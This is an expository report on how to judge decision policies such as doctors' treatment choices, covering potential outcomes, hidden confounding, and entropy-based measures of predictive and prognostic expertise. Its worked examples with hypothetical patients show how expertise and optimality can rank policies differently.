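# Expertise and optimality: judging decision policies by how their choices track outcomes

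## Policies, potential outcomes and success measures

A decision policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that maps the known facts of a case to an action. A doctor's prescribing habits amount to a policy, and so do a judge's sentencing habits. The usual way to judge a policy is to measure how much it yields of some quantity worth having. Another way is to ask whether its actions change from case to case only because their consequences would change. The two standards often agree, but not always.

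Dr Hale and Dr Moss are surgeons at the same hospital. After treatment, Hale's patients live another 8 years on average and Moss's live another 6.5. Which of the two is the expert?

| Patient | Age | Years lived with new surgery | Years lived with standard treatment | Effect of surgery | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 68 | 14 | 13 | +1 | Hale |
| Torey | 72 | 9 | 8 | +1 | Hale |
| Ruth | 70 | 3 | 6 | −3 | Hale |
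| Robert | 81 | 2 | 5 | −3 | Hale |
| Peter | 81 | 10 | 8 | +2 | Moss |
| Caren | 76 | 0 | 6 | −6 | Moss |
| Joyce | 66 | 1 | 4 | −3 | Moss |
| Nick | 72 | 1 | 6 | −5 | Moss |

The hypothetical patients and their numbers come from *8.1 Need for individual causal effects*, a page on Stef van Buuren's website. This report adds the two doctors. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one for each available action: $Y_1$ is the number of years the patient would live with the new surgery, and $Y_0$ is the number with standard treatment. A patient's *treatment effect* is $Y_1 - Y_0$, so John gains a year from the surgery and Caren loses six. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this framework to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and to Donald Rubin, who extended it to non-experimental data in 1974.

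The two columns show that Moss chooses treatments better than Hale. Hale never uses the new surgery, so John and Torey each lose a year. Moss gives every patient whichever treatment is better for that patient, and so operates only on Peter. Moss's average is lower because Moss's patients are sicker. Applying both rules to all eight people gives a fairer comparison, with an average of 7 years under Hale's rule and 7.5 under Moss's. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) defines the value of a doctor's strategy this way, as the average outcome if everyone in a common population were treated according to it.

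Moss's rule requires knowing each person's treatment effect, but real doctors work from *features*, the facts about a patient that they can observe before choosing. The only feature in the table is age, which doesn't separate Peter from Robert (both 81, one helped and one harmed) or Torey from Nick (both 72). In *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, Manski (2005) works out the best rule for a planner in this position, such as a physician or a judge. The rule is to give people with the same observed features the treatment with the highest average welfare for that group. Here that means operating only on 68-year-olds. Operating on nobody gives an average of 7 years. Knowing ages adds an eighth of a year to that average, while knowing each person's treatment effect adds half a year, so a doctor limited to ages could not match Moss, however good their judgment.

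### One outcome per patient

Nobody ever sees such a table in full. If Joyce has standard treatment, her doctor learns that she lived four more years, but not that she would have lived only one after surgery. *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, the companion page on van Buuren's site, points out that at least half of the information needed to calculate individual effects is always missing. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. One of Holland's examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The child's test score at the end of the year is known, but nobody can observe the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard programme.

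The ways around this problem all rest on assumptions. Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that a unit behaves the same way each time, which is why flicking a light switch twice seems to reveal both outcomes. For people, researchers mostly estimate averages instead. A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so the people who receive it resemble, on average, those who don't, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. In van Buuren's table, that effect is −2 years.

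Ordinary medical records are harder to use because doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose Moss treated all eight patients. The three who had surgery would live 11 years on average and the other five 5.4 years, so surgery would appear to add 5.6 years. Yet giving it to everyone would shorten lives by two years on average. The comparison is misleading because Moss, a good doctor, chose surgery for the patients who would do well with it, and they happen to be patients who would also have done well without it.

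If the records contained whatever Moss had noticed about these patients, an analyst could compare similar patients. If they don't, there may be *hidden confounding*, where some unrecorded feature influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives a simple case. A drug causes weight gain in people who have a certain enzyme and does nothing in everyone else. Prescribers saw lab results and gave the drug only to people with the enzyme, but the lab results never reached the dataset. In the data the drug appears to cause weight gain, and an analyst could not tell from the data that most of the population might not react to it at all. A larger dataset of the same kind would not help, because it would also lack the lab results.

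Something like this seems to happen in intensive care. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) used three large hospital databases to estimate how mechanical ventilation affects deaths among the patients who receive it. Even after they adjusted for age, sex, a standard severity score and physiological signals, ventilation appeared to raise mortality in all three. They regard this as a near-certain sign of hidden confounding, since doctors usually have good reason to ventilate a patient. One plausible confounder is how much difficulty breathing the physician perceived at the bedside, which the electronic record doesn't contain.

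### Knowledge, aims and luck

Even with equally sick patients and complete records, a doctor's average result would reflect a mix of the doctor's knowledge, the doctor's goals, and luck.

Luck is easy to underrate when judging a decision by its outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic psychology experiment with 692 participants, who read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. In one version, his physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated this decision at 1.81 on average if they read that the operation succeeded and 0.45 if they read that it failed, even though the decision and the information behind it were identical. The effect appeared even among people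 who said that outcomes shouldn't count. Averaging over many cases reduces the role of luck, but slowly. A surgeon who performs ten such operations has a 43% chance of losing no patients, so two equally good surgeons could easily end up with different records.

More cases do not solve the problem of measuring knowledge. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, considers a decision-maker and an adviser, one of whom knows everything the other knows and something more. In each round there is a safe option that pays 2 and a risky one that pays either 1 or 3. Both parties simply favour whichever option they expect to pay more, and an outsider sees the choice, the advice and the payoff of the chosen option. Suppose the long-run record looks like this:

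- In a third of rounds, both favour the safe option.
- In a third, both favour the risky option, and it pays 3 four times out of five.
- In the remaining third, the decision-maker plays safe against the adviser's recommendation.

Babichenko shows that this record fits two opposite explanations. In one, the adviser is better informed, and the risky options that the decision-maker turned down would have succeeded four times in five. In the other, the decision-maker is better informed, and those options would have succeeded only two times in five, too rarely to be worth taking. The explanations differ only in the outcomes of options that nobody took, so no amount of data of this kind can show which is correct.

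Shahn and Stensrud suggest a check that uses evidence from outside the record, namely the average results of treating everyone and of treating no one, which a randomised trial can supply. If doctors operated only on people with red hair, and hair colour had nothing to do with the effect of surgery, the overall result would be the same as if the hospital had assigned the same number of operations at random. A better result than random assignment would produce means the choices are associated with something that alters the effect of surgery. In the eight-patient table, three operations assigned at random would give an expected average of 6.25 years, and Moss's three give 7.5.

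A policy can pass this check and still score poorly. Suppose a surgeon can recognise the two patients whom surgery would hurt most, Caren and Nick, and operates on the other six. This surgeon's six operations yield about 6.4 years on average, while six operations by lot would yield 5.5, so the surgeon plainly knows something. But Hale, who knows nothing about who benefits and refuses to operate, gets a better average of 7 years.

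Babichenko observes that if the results of the unchosen options were visible, it would be trivial to identify the better-informed party as the one whose decisions yield the higher average payoff. This works only because the model assumes that everyone wants the same payoff. A well-informed person who wants something else could also score badly.

### Optimal by which measure?

A *success measure* is the quantity used to score a policy. Economists usually call it a utility or welfare function. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions, uses a reward function, which assigns a value to taking a given action in a given state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest sum of expected rewards, and treats this as an instance of the older principle of maximising expected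 utility. A policy is *optimal* if it achieves the highest attainable value of the chosen measure, so the term has meaning only relative to a measure.

So far the measure has been years of life. Manski's physician instead uses health minus the cost of treatment, in comparable units. Suppose the new surgery has a long and painful recovery, which patients consider as bad as losing a year and a half of life. Four policies then score as follows.

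| Policy | Average years lived | Average years lived, minus 1.5 for each operation |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on nobody | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Operate on everybody | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Operate on John, Torey and Peter | 7.50 | 6.94 |
| Operate on Peter only | 7.25 | 7.06 |

Operating on John, Torey and Peter is optimal if only years lived count. If recovery also counts, that policy does worse than operating on nobody, and operating on Peter alone becomes optimal. The surgeons who follow these two policies have the same knowledge about the eight patients, but an observer who scored both by years lived would wrongly conclude that the one who operates only on Peter is less skilled.

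Measures can also differ in how they treat harm. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, start from the medical maxim "do no harm", which they interpret to mean that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose a drug would save 20 of 100 patients, kill 10 and make no difference to the other 70, and no test can tell the patients apart. If all deaths count equally, the best policy is to give everyone the drug, for a net gain of 10 lives. If a death the drug causes counts three times as much as a death it could have prevented, the weighted loss of 30 exceeds the gain of 20, so the best policy is to withhold the drug.

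This second measure also depends on both potential outcomes for each patient, only one of which is ever observed. A trial would show that survival is 10 percentage points higher with the drug, but the difference would be the same whether the drug saved 20 of every 100 patients and killed 10, or saved 10 and killed none. The data can't fully determine which policy is optimal, so Ben-Michael and colleagues look for policies that limit the worst case. When they applied the method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended rules varied substantially with the weight given to harm and the policy used as a benchmark.

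Doctors' aims are often hard to express as a single number. Shahn and Stensrud mention heart valve replacement, where a less invasive procedure did better than open surgery on important short-term outcomes in trials. Surgeons often still prefer open surgery for younger patients, who have more years to benefit from a longer-lasting valve. Someone who scored those surgeons on short-term outcomes would count this preference as an error.

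*Defining Expertise* (Hüyük, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that doesn't require a success measure. Under this standard, a policy shows expertise to the extent that its actions vary with the potential outcomes. Operating on John, Torey and Peter meets the standard, and so does operating on Peter alone, because in both cases the patients' treatment effects predict every decision. Operating on red-haired patients doesn't meet it if hair colour is irrelevant to the outcome, even if those patients happen to do well.

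Hüyük and colleagues wanted to improve estimates of treatment effects from existing records. Methods for doing this often assume nothing about the decision-maker except that every patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. Many are also designed to remove the doctor's influence as a source of bias. Hüyük and colleagues argue that this can discard evidence, because if doctors are trying to pick the best treatment and know something about which one it is, the treatments they prescribe more often are likely to be more effective. Their argument doesn't solve the problem of hidden confounding, since their setup assumes that the records include every feature on which the decisions depended.

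## How expertise is defined and calculated

To turn this standard into a number, Hüyük and colleagues define expertise as the share of an observer's uncertainty about a doctor's next action that would disappear if the observer could see the patient's potential outcomes.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). If an action $A$ takes the value $a$ with probability $P(a)$, its entropy in bits is

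$$H(A) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible results. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 because its result is certain. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the two terms of the sum are 0.311 and 0.5, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three requirements: the measure has no sudden jumps, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and splitting one choice into two successive choices leaves the total unchanged.

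Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone tosses one chosen at random. The toss comes up heads three times in four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. An observer who sees which coin it is faces 1 bit of uncertainty half the time and none the other half, which averages to 0.5 bits. This average is the *conditional entropy* of the toss given the coin, written $H(\text{toss}\mid\text{coin})$. The difference, $0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits, is the *mutual information* between the coin and the toss.

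Learning that the coin is the fair one raises an observer's uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. But Shannon showed that *on average*, knowing one variable never increases the uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only if the two are independent. The proofs below all depend on this fact.

Mutual information is also the same in both directions. Seeing the toss reduces uncertainty about which coin it was from 1 bit to 0.689, again a reduction of 0.311. This symmetry is useful to Hüyük and colleagues, who want to use doctors' decisions as evidence about outcomes, because a decision reveals as many bits about the outcomes as the outcomes would reveal about the decision.

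### Predictive and prognostic expertise

There are two definitions, which differ in what the observer gets to see. *Predictive expertise* uses only the treatment effect, and *prognostic expertise* uses both potential outcomes:

$$E_{pred} = 1-\frac{H(A\mid Y_1-Y_0)}{H(A)}, \qquad E_{prog} = 1-\frac{H(A\mid Y_0,Y_1)}{H(A)}.$$

If $Z$ stands for whichever of these the observer sees, both definitions have the same form:

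$$1-\frac{H(A\mid Z)}{H(A)} = \frac{H(A)-H(A\mid Z)}{H(A)} = \frac{I(A;Z)}{H(A)},$$

where $I(A;Z)$ is the mutual information between the action and $Z$. If the coin in the drawer were a patient's potential outcomes and the toss were the doctor's prescription, the doctor's expertise would be 0.311/0.811, or 0.38.

A score of 0 means that the action is independent of $Z$, and a score of 1 means that $Z$ fully determines the action. Hüyük and colleagues call a policy that scores 1 a *perfect expert*. Dividing by $H(A)$ puts a surgeon who rarely operates on the same scale as one who operates on half of all patients. Dr Hale, who never operates, has no score because $H(A)$ is zero.

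One sentence in *Defining Expertise* mistakenly describes prognostic expertise as the portion of randomness that remains after someone observes both potential outcomes, but the formula gives the portion removed. Both measures need both potential outcomes for each patient, so in practice models have to estimate them.

The terms "prognostic" and "predictive" come from medicine. *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2018) explains that a prognostic marker indicates how a patient is likely to fare whatever the treatment, while a predictive marker indicates how much a patient is likely to benefit from it. People often confuse the two. One of the paper's examples is non-small cell lung cancer, where doctors routinely used gender and histology (the type of tissue in the tumour) to choose treatments, although both turned out to be prognostic rather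 than predictive. Prognostic expertise is broader than the medical term suggests, because anyone who knows both potential outcomes also knows the treatment effect.

Hüyük and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of expertise with a doctor and a teacher. The doctor tries to prescribe whatever will benefit each patient most, so the prescriptions depend on the treatment effect. The teacher gives extra explanations to the students who understand the lesson least, whether or not they would gain the most. In a class of four, for example, the teacher might help the two students who would otherwise get the lowest marks.

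| Student | Mark without help | Mark with help | Effect of help | Gets help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 50 | +10 | Yes |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | +20 | Yes |
| Cleo | 70 | 80 | +10 | No |
| Dev | 70 | 90 | +20 | No |

Half the class gets help, so $H(A)$ is 1 bit. An observer who knows only that a student would gain 10 marks can't tell whether the student is Ana, who gets help, or Cleo, who doesn't. The same is true of the two students who would gain 20. Knowing the effect therefore removes none of the uncertainty about who gets help, and the teacher's predictive expertise is 0. Knowing both marks removes all of it, so the teacher's prognostic expertise is 1.

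The teacher may have a good reason for this policy, such as narrowing the gap between students. Hüyük and colleagues mention funding bodies that give the most money to the institutions that need it most, rather than to those that would use it best. The same pattern can arise when people select themselves. For example, students who attend optional lectures may be those who would have got higher grades anyway.

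The reverse is impossible: no policy can have more predictive expertise than prognostic expertise. An observer who knows both potential outcomes can subtract one from the other, so telling them the treatment effect adds nothing. Taking the outcomes away and leaving only the effect can't reduce their average uncertainty. In symbols,

$$H(A\mid Y_0,Y_1) = H(A\mid Y_0,Y_1,\,Y_1-Y_0) \le H(A\mid Y_1-Y_0).$$

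Dividing both sides by $H(A)$ and subtracting each from 1 reverses the inequality, so $E_{pred}\le E_{prog}$. The two are equal when the action depends on the outcomes only through the treatment effect, as Dr Moss's does.

In *Learning Personalized Treatment Decisions in Precision Medicine*, Vollenweider, Schürch and colleagues (2024) apply the same ratio to any variable $Z$ and call it *Z-bias*. They avoid the word "expertise" because a doctor who always chose the worse treatment would also score 1. They use the same argument as above to show that the pair of outcomes accounts for at least as much of the variation in treatment as either outcome alone.

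### In-context variability

A doctor's actions might vary because patients differ, or because the doctor treats identical patients differently. Suppose one doctor tosses a fair coin for each patient, and another treats everyone with brown eyes, who happen to make up half the patients. In both cases $H(A)$ is 1 bit. But an observer who knew every patient's features could predict everything the second doctor does and nothing the first one does. Hüyük and colleagues capture the difference with *in-context action variability*,

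$$C=\frac{H(A\mid X)}{H(A)},$$

where $X$ stands for the patient's features. The coin-tossing doctor has a $C$ of 1, and the doctor who goes by eye colour has a $C$ of 0.

In this example, a clinic sees four equally common kinds of patient, and the outcome is how many of the next ten days the patient feels well. Mild cases are better off without the drug because of its side effects. The doctor never prescribes it to them in the morning but is less careful in the afternoon.

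| Patient | Well days without drug | Well days with drug | Effect of drug | Chance of getting drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 6 | +4 | 100% |
| Moderate | 5 | 9 | +4 | 50% |
| Mild, morning appointment | 9 | 8 | −1 | 0% |
| Mild, afternoon appointment | 9 | 8 | −1 | 50% |

The last column averages to 1/2, so half of all patients get the drug and $H(A)$ is 1 bit. The remaining steps are to sort the patients into groups by what the observer knows, find the entropy within each group, and average the results.

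- **Treatment effect.** Among patients who would gain four days, three-quarters get the drug, which leaves 0.811 bits. Among patients who would lose a day, one-quarter get it, which also leaves 0.811 bits. The average is 0.811, so predictive expertise is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189.
- **Both outcomes.** The observer can now tell severe cases (0 bits) from moderate ones (1 bit), but still can't tell the two kinds of mild case apart (0.811 bits). The average is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.811 = 0.656, so prognostic expertise is 0.344.
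- **All features.** Severe cases and morning mild cases leave no uncertainty, and the other two kinds leave 1 bit each. The average is 0.5 bits, so $C$ is 0.5.

Half of the variation in prescriptions is therefore due to chance, and the potential outcomes account for another 34%. The remaining 16% comes from the time of the appointment, which doesn't affect how the patient will do. If the doctor stopped giving the drug to mild cases in the afternoon, that 16% would fall to zero. Prognostic expertise would rise to 0.74 and $C$ would fall to 0.26, so the two would add up to 1.

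### Why expertise and in-context variability add up to at most 1

Hüyük and colleagues prove that the sum can never exceed 1, for either kind of expertise. With $Z$ again standing for the treatment effect or the pair of outcomes, the sum is

$$E + C = 1-\frac{H(A\mid Z)}{H(A)}+\frac{H(A\mid X)}{H(A)}.$$

The proof has two steps.

1. The doctor acts on the features alone, plus perhaps some randomness. For an observer who already knows the features, learning the outcomes is no further help in predicting the action, so $H(A\mid X)=H(A\mid X,Z)$.
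2. Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so $H(A\mid X,Z)\le H(A\mid Z)$.

Together these give $H(A\mid X)\le H(A\mid Z)$. The last term in the sum is therefore no larger than the one before it, so $E+C\le 1$. Intuitively, $1-C$ is the share of the variation in actions that the features account for. A doctor can respond to potential outcomes only through features that give some clue to them, so the outcomes can't account for more of the variation than the features do.

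In the clinic, the shortfall from 1 was entirely due to an irrelevant feature, but predictive expertise can also fall below 1 when a policy uses only relevant features. Suppose half of all patients have a genetic marker, and a drug helps 90% of those with the marker and 10% of those without it, and has no effect on the rest. A doctor who gives the drug to exactly the patients with the marker is using the only relevant feature, and has a $C$ of 0. But the doctor's predictive expertise is only 0.53, because knowing whether the drug would help a patient doesn't fully reveal whether they have the marker.

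The first step of the proof is an assumption about the world, and it fails if $X$ leaves out something the doctor noticed. Under Moss's rule, John, Torey and Peter get surgery and the other five patients in the earlier table don't. The treatment effect determines every decision, so predictive expertise is 1. If the hospital records only ages, however, $X$ doesn't fully determine the decisions, because one of the two 72-year-olds and one of the two 81-year-olds get surgery. Knowing age leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the decision, out of an original 0.954, so $C$ is 0.52 and the sum of $C$ and predictive expertise is 1.52. The theorem doesn't apply here because Moss evidently knew more than the patients' ages.

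Breunig (2026), in *Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint*, writes the usual version of this assumption as $I(Y_a;A\mid X)=0$ for each potential outcome $Y_a$, which means that among people with the same recorded features, neither outcome carries information about who gets the treatment. Hidden confounding breaks this assumption, as when motivation affects both whether people join a training programme and what they would earn after it. Some researchers look for such cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which is about college advisers, examines whether human judgement adds anything to the data available to an algorithm. It proves that advisers can target their actions expertly, in its sense, only if those actions are still associated with students' later outcomes after accounting for that data. In Hüyük and colleagues' setup, such an association can arise only through the effect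 of the action itself, because their $X$ includes everything that the decision depends on.

### Perfect experts and randomised trials

If expertise is 1, $C$ must be 0, so a perfect expert always does the same thing for patients with the same features. The converse is false, because the doctor who decides by eye colour is just as predictable but has no expertise if eye colour is unrelated to the outcomes.

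This makes it hard to learn from a perfect expert's records. Estimating treatment effects usually requires *overlap*, meaning that patients with any given set of features have some chance of receiving each treatment. $H(A\mid X)$ is an average of the entropies for groups of patients with the same features. Because entropies can't be negative, the average is zero only if every group's entropy is zero, which means that either everyone in the group gets the treatment or nobody does. The records then contain no similar patients who received the alternative. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that decisions contain the most information about outcomes when comparing similar patients is hardest. Vollenweider and colleagues point out that overlap can also fail when $C$ is well above 0. In the clinic, $C$ is 0.5, but every severe case gets the drug, so the records contain no evidence of how severe cases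 fare without it.

A randomised trial is at the other extreme, because it gives everyone the same chance of treatment regardless of their features. The features therefore don't help predict who gets treated, so $C$ is 1 and both kinds of expertise must be 0. This is true even if the trial treats two people for every one in the control group. The doctors running the trial may know a lot about who would benefit, but the design stops them from acting on that knowledge.

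### Entropy or variance?

Hüyük and colleagues considered basing their definitions on variance but rejected it, mainly because variance measures spread around an average and they wanted to measure uncertainty. They also give two technical reasons. First, actions are categories, so calculating a variance means assigning numbers to them, and the result depends on the numbers. Labelling the two actions −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, for example, quadruples the variance. Second, variance depends on units. They write that doubling every recorded outcome would double the variance (it would actually quadruple it) but leave the entropy unchanged. The entropy is unchanged only when outcomes take separate, countable values, since the entropy of a continuous quantity rises by 1 bit when the quantity doubles. This doesn't affect their definitions, because mutual information, as Breunig notes, stays the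 same under any one-to-one recoding.

These technical objections are weaker than they look. They apply to variance on its own, but expertise is a ratio, and a ratio of variances avoids most of the difficulty. *Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) discusses one such ratio, which in the present notation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid Z]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}.$$

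This ratio is the share of the variance in $A$ that $Z$ accounts for, and it equals 1 exactly when $Z$ determines $A$. With only two actions, relabelling them multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the ratio doesn't change. The units of the outcomes don't matter either, because the outcomes only sort patients into groups. In the clinic, the ratio is 0.25 for the treatment effect and 0.375 for both outcomes, fairly close to the entropy-based scores of 0.19 and 0.34.

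Entropy has a clearer advantage when there are three or more treatments. Suppose half the patients are mild cases, who always get drug 1, and the other half are severe cases, who get drug 0 or drug 2 with equal probability. The average drug number is 1 in both groups, so the variance ratio is 0, even though severity affects the prescription. Swapping the labels of drugs 1 and 2 raises the variance ratio to 0.82. The entropy ratio is 0.67 with either set of labels.

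## A misinformed policy and a risk-averse policy compared

Hüyük and colleagues compare two policies to show how expertise can differ from optimality. The first is based on a false belief about which patients benefit from a treatment, and the second on a true belief combined with a cautious aim. They correctly report that the second policy has more expertise. They also report that the first has the better average outcome, but the average outcomes are equal.

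In their example, each patient has three independent features, $X_A$, $X_B$ and $X_C$, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. A patient's outcome is $Y_0=0$ without treatment and $Y_1=X_A+X_B$ with it, so the treatment effect is also $X_A+X_B$. $X_C$ does not affect the outcome.

- The *misinformed policy* treats a patient when $x_A+x_C>0$. It would treat exactly the patients who benefit if $X_C$ mattered and $X_B$ didn't.
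- The *risk-averse policy* treats a patient when $x_A+x_B>1$. It uses the right features, but reserves treatment for patients who would benefit a lot.

The features can combine in 27 equally likely ways, so it is enough to picture 27 patients, one of each kind.

| Effect of treatment | Patients | Treated under misinformed policy | Treated under risk-averse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
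| +1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 9 | 3 |

Under the misinformed policy, two patients gain 2, three gain 1 and one loses 1, for a total of 6. Under the risk-averse policy, three patients gain 2, also for a total of 6. Both policies therefore have a mean outcome of 6/27, or 2/9, but Hüyük and colleagues print a strict inequality. The means are still equal, at 1/6, if each feature is instead continuous and uniform between −1 and 1. The best possible policy in the original example treats all nine patients who would benefit, for a total of 12 and a mean of 4/9.

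The risk-averse policy has an expertise of 1, because the treatment effect determines every decision. Under the misinformed policy, the probability of treatment is 2/3 for patients who would gain 2, and it falls by 1/6 with each unit decrease in the effect, reaching 0 for patients who would lose 2. An observer who knows nothing about a patient has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the decision, and one who knows the effect still has 0.775 bits on average. The misinformed policy's predictive expertise is therefore $1 - 0.775/0.918 = 0.156$. Its prognostic expertise is the same, since $Y_0$ is 0 for everybody.

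$X_C$ accounts for only part of the shortfall. If the observer who knows the effect also learned $X_C$, a further 46% of the original uncertainty would disappear. The remaining 38% arises because the policy ignores $X_B$. Two patients with the same effect and the same $X_C$ can still get different treatment, because the effect comes from $X_A$ in one and from $X_B$ in the other.

### A version in which the misinformed policy scores higher

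The example's point still holds despite the arithmetic, and a small change to the numbers shows it. In this report's own variant, $X_A$ counts double, so $Y_1=2X_A+X_B$. To match, the misinformed policy now treats when $2x_A+x_C>0$, and the risk-averse policy treats when $2x_A+x_B>2$.

| Effect of treatment | Patients | Treated under misinformed policy | Treated under risk-averse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
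| +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| +2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| +1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 or −3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 12 | 3 |

The misinformed policy now has a mean outcome of 2/3 and the risk-averse policy 1/3, against an optimum of 7/9. The misinformed policy does well because it is right about the feature that matters most, and its error about the other feature rarely makes a decision worse. Its expertise also rises, to about 0.545, but remains well below the risk-averse policy's 1. Ranking the two policies by mean outcome therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by expertise.

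### Success measures that change the ranking

Mean outcome is only one way of scoring the policies. The next table shows totals for the 27 patients under several others.

| Measure | Original: misinformed | Original: risk-averse | Variant: misinformed | Variant: risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of outcomes | 6 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| Sum of outcomes, losses counted double | 5 | 6 | 17 | 9 |
| Sum of outcomes, minus 1.5 per treatment | −7.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
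| Number of patients who benefit | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

In the original example, the two policies tie, so giving harm even slightly more weight than benefit favours the risk-averse policy. In the variant, the misinformed policy harms one patient but does a great deal of good elsewhere, so a loss would have to count more than ten times as much as a gain of the same size for the risk-averse policy to be better.

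Adding a cost per treatment is a more effective way to reverse the ranking. The misinformed policy treats nine patients in the original and twelve in the variant, while the risk-averse policy treats three in both. Any cost therefore breaks the tie in the original in favor of the risk-averse policy, and any cost above 1 reverses the order in the variant. A capacity limit has a similar effect. If a clinic could treat only three of the 27 patients, the risk-averse policy would be the best one available in both versions.

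This suggests that "risk-averse" is a slightly odd name. The features determine the outcome exactly, so a doctor who knows $x_A$ and $x_B$ faces no risk. Treating everyone with a positive effect would harm nobody, and raising the threshold to 1 denies six patients a benefit without making anyone safer. The threshold makes sense if treatment has a downside that the outcome doesn't measure. In the original example, the risk-averse policy is exactly optimal when that downside is equivalent to losing between 1 and 2 units of outcome. The threshold would also make sense for a doctor who was unsure of the predicted effects, but the example contains no such uncertainty.

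### Whether experts are preferable

Hüyük and colleagues argue that experts are sometimes more desirable than optimal policies. Their main case is healthcare, where patients respond differently to treatments, so prescriptions should vary, but only with clinically relevant factors. On this view, the risk-averse policy might be better because it varies its actions only when needed, while the misinformed policy favors some patients for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

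They also object that the misinformed policy performs well at the expense of patients who would have benefited from treatment but go untreated because of their $X_C$. This happens to four of the 27 patients in the original example and two in the variant. But the risk-averse policy leaves more patients untreated who would have benefited, six in the original example and nine in the variant, so the objection counts more against that policy.

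The risk-averse policy also harms nobody, while the misinformed policy harms one patient in 27. And it always makes the same decision for patients with the same treatment effect. Of the three patients who would gain 2, the misinformed policy turns away the one whose $X_C$ is −1, and a doctor would struggle to justify that decision to the patient.

It is less clear how much consistency is worth. In the original example, a patient who would gain 1 has an even chance of treatment under the misinformed policy and no chance under the risk-averse one. That patient may well prefer an arbitrary chance of treatment to being refused on principle. The comparison is also little evidence against optimal policies, since the misinformed policy isn't optimal. The policy that treats everybody with a positive effect also has an expertise of 1, harms nobody and has the highest mean outcome.

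A better reason to value the expert is that correct knowledge remains useful when the aim changes. Suppose a hospital can't change what its doctors believe but can tell them how large a predicted benefit to require. Lowering the risk-averse doctor's threshold from 1 to 0 doubles the mean outcome, from 2/9 to 4/9. No threshold on $x_A+x_C$ gets the misinformed doctor above 2/9. In the variant, the same instruction raises the risk-averse doctor's mean outcome from 1/3 to 7/9, while no threshold gets the misinformed doctor above 2/3. A hospital that can set the aim should therefore hire the expert, but in the variant, one that must accept each policy as it stands and cares only about the mean outcome should choose the misinformed doctor.

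### Principal fairness

The complaint about arbitrary treatment resembles an idea from research on discrimination. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose that a decision-maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Write $G$ for a protected attribute, such as race or sex. In the notation used so far, a policy satisfies *principal fairness* if

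$$P(A\mid Y_0,Y_1,G)=P(A\mid Y_0,Y_1).$$

Among people with the same pair of potential outcomes, every group must have the same chance of each action. Statisticians call a set of people with the same pair a *principal stratum*, hence the name.

Imai and Jiang illustrate the definition with judges who detain or release people awaiting trial. The outcome is whether the person commits a new crime, which gives four strata.

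| Stratum | New crime if released? | New crime if detained? | Detained in group A | Detained in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 |

The detention rates are 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% in both groups, so the decisions are fair in this sense. Overall, the judges detain 50% of group A and 44% of group B, because group A contains more dangerous people. The decisions would violate fairness criteria that use only observed outcomes. Among people who went on to commit a new crime, for example, the judges had detained 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

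Principal fairness and prognostic expertise use the same information, and a perfect expert of either kind satisfies principal fairness for every possible attribute. If the potential outcomes settle the action, nothing is left for group membership to influence. A weaker version of this holds for any level of expertise. The uncertainty that remains once an observer knows both outcomes is $H(A\mid Y_0,Y_1)$, and learning $G$ can't remove more uncertainty than there is. Dividing by $H(A)$ gives

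$$\frac{I(A;G\mid Y_0,Y_1)}{H(A)}\le 1-E_{prog}.$$

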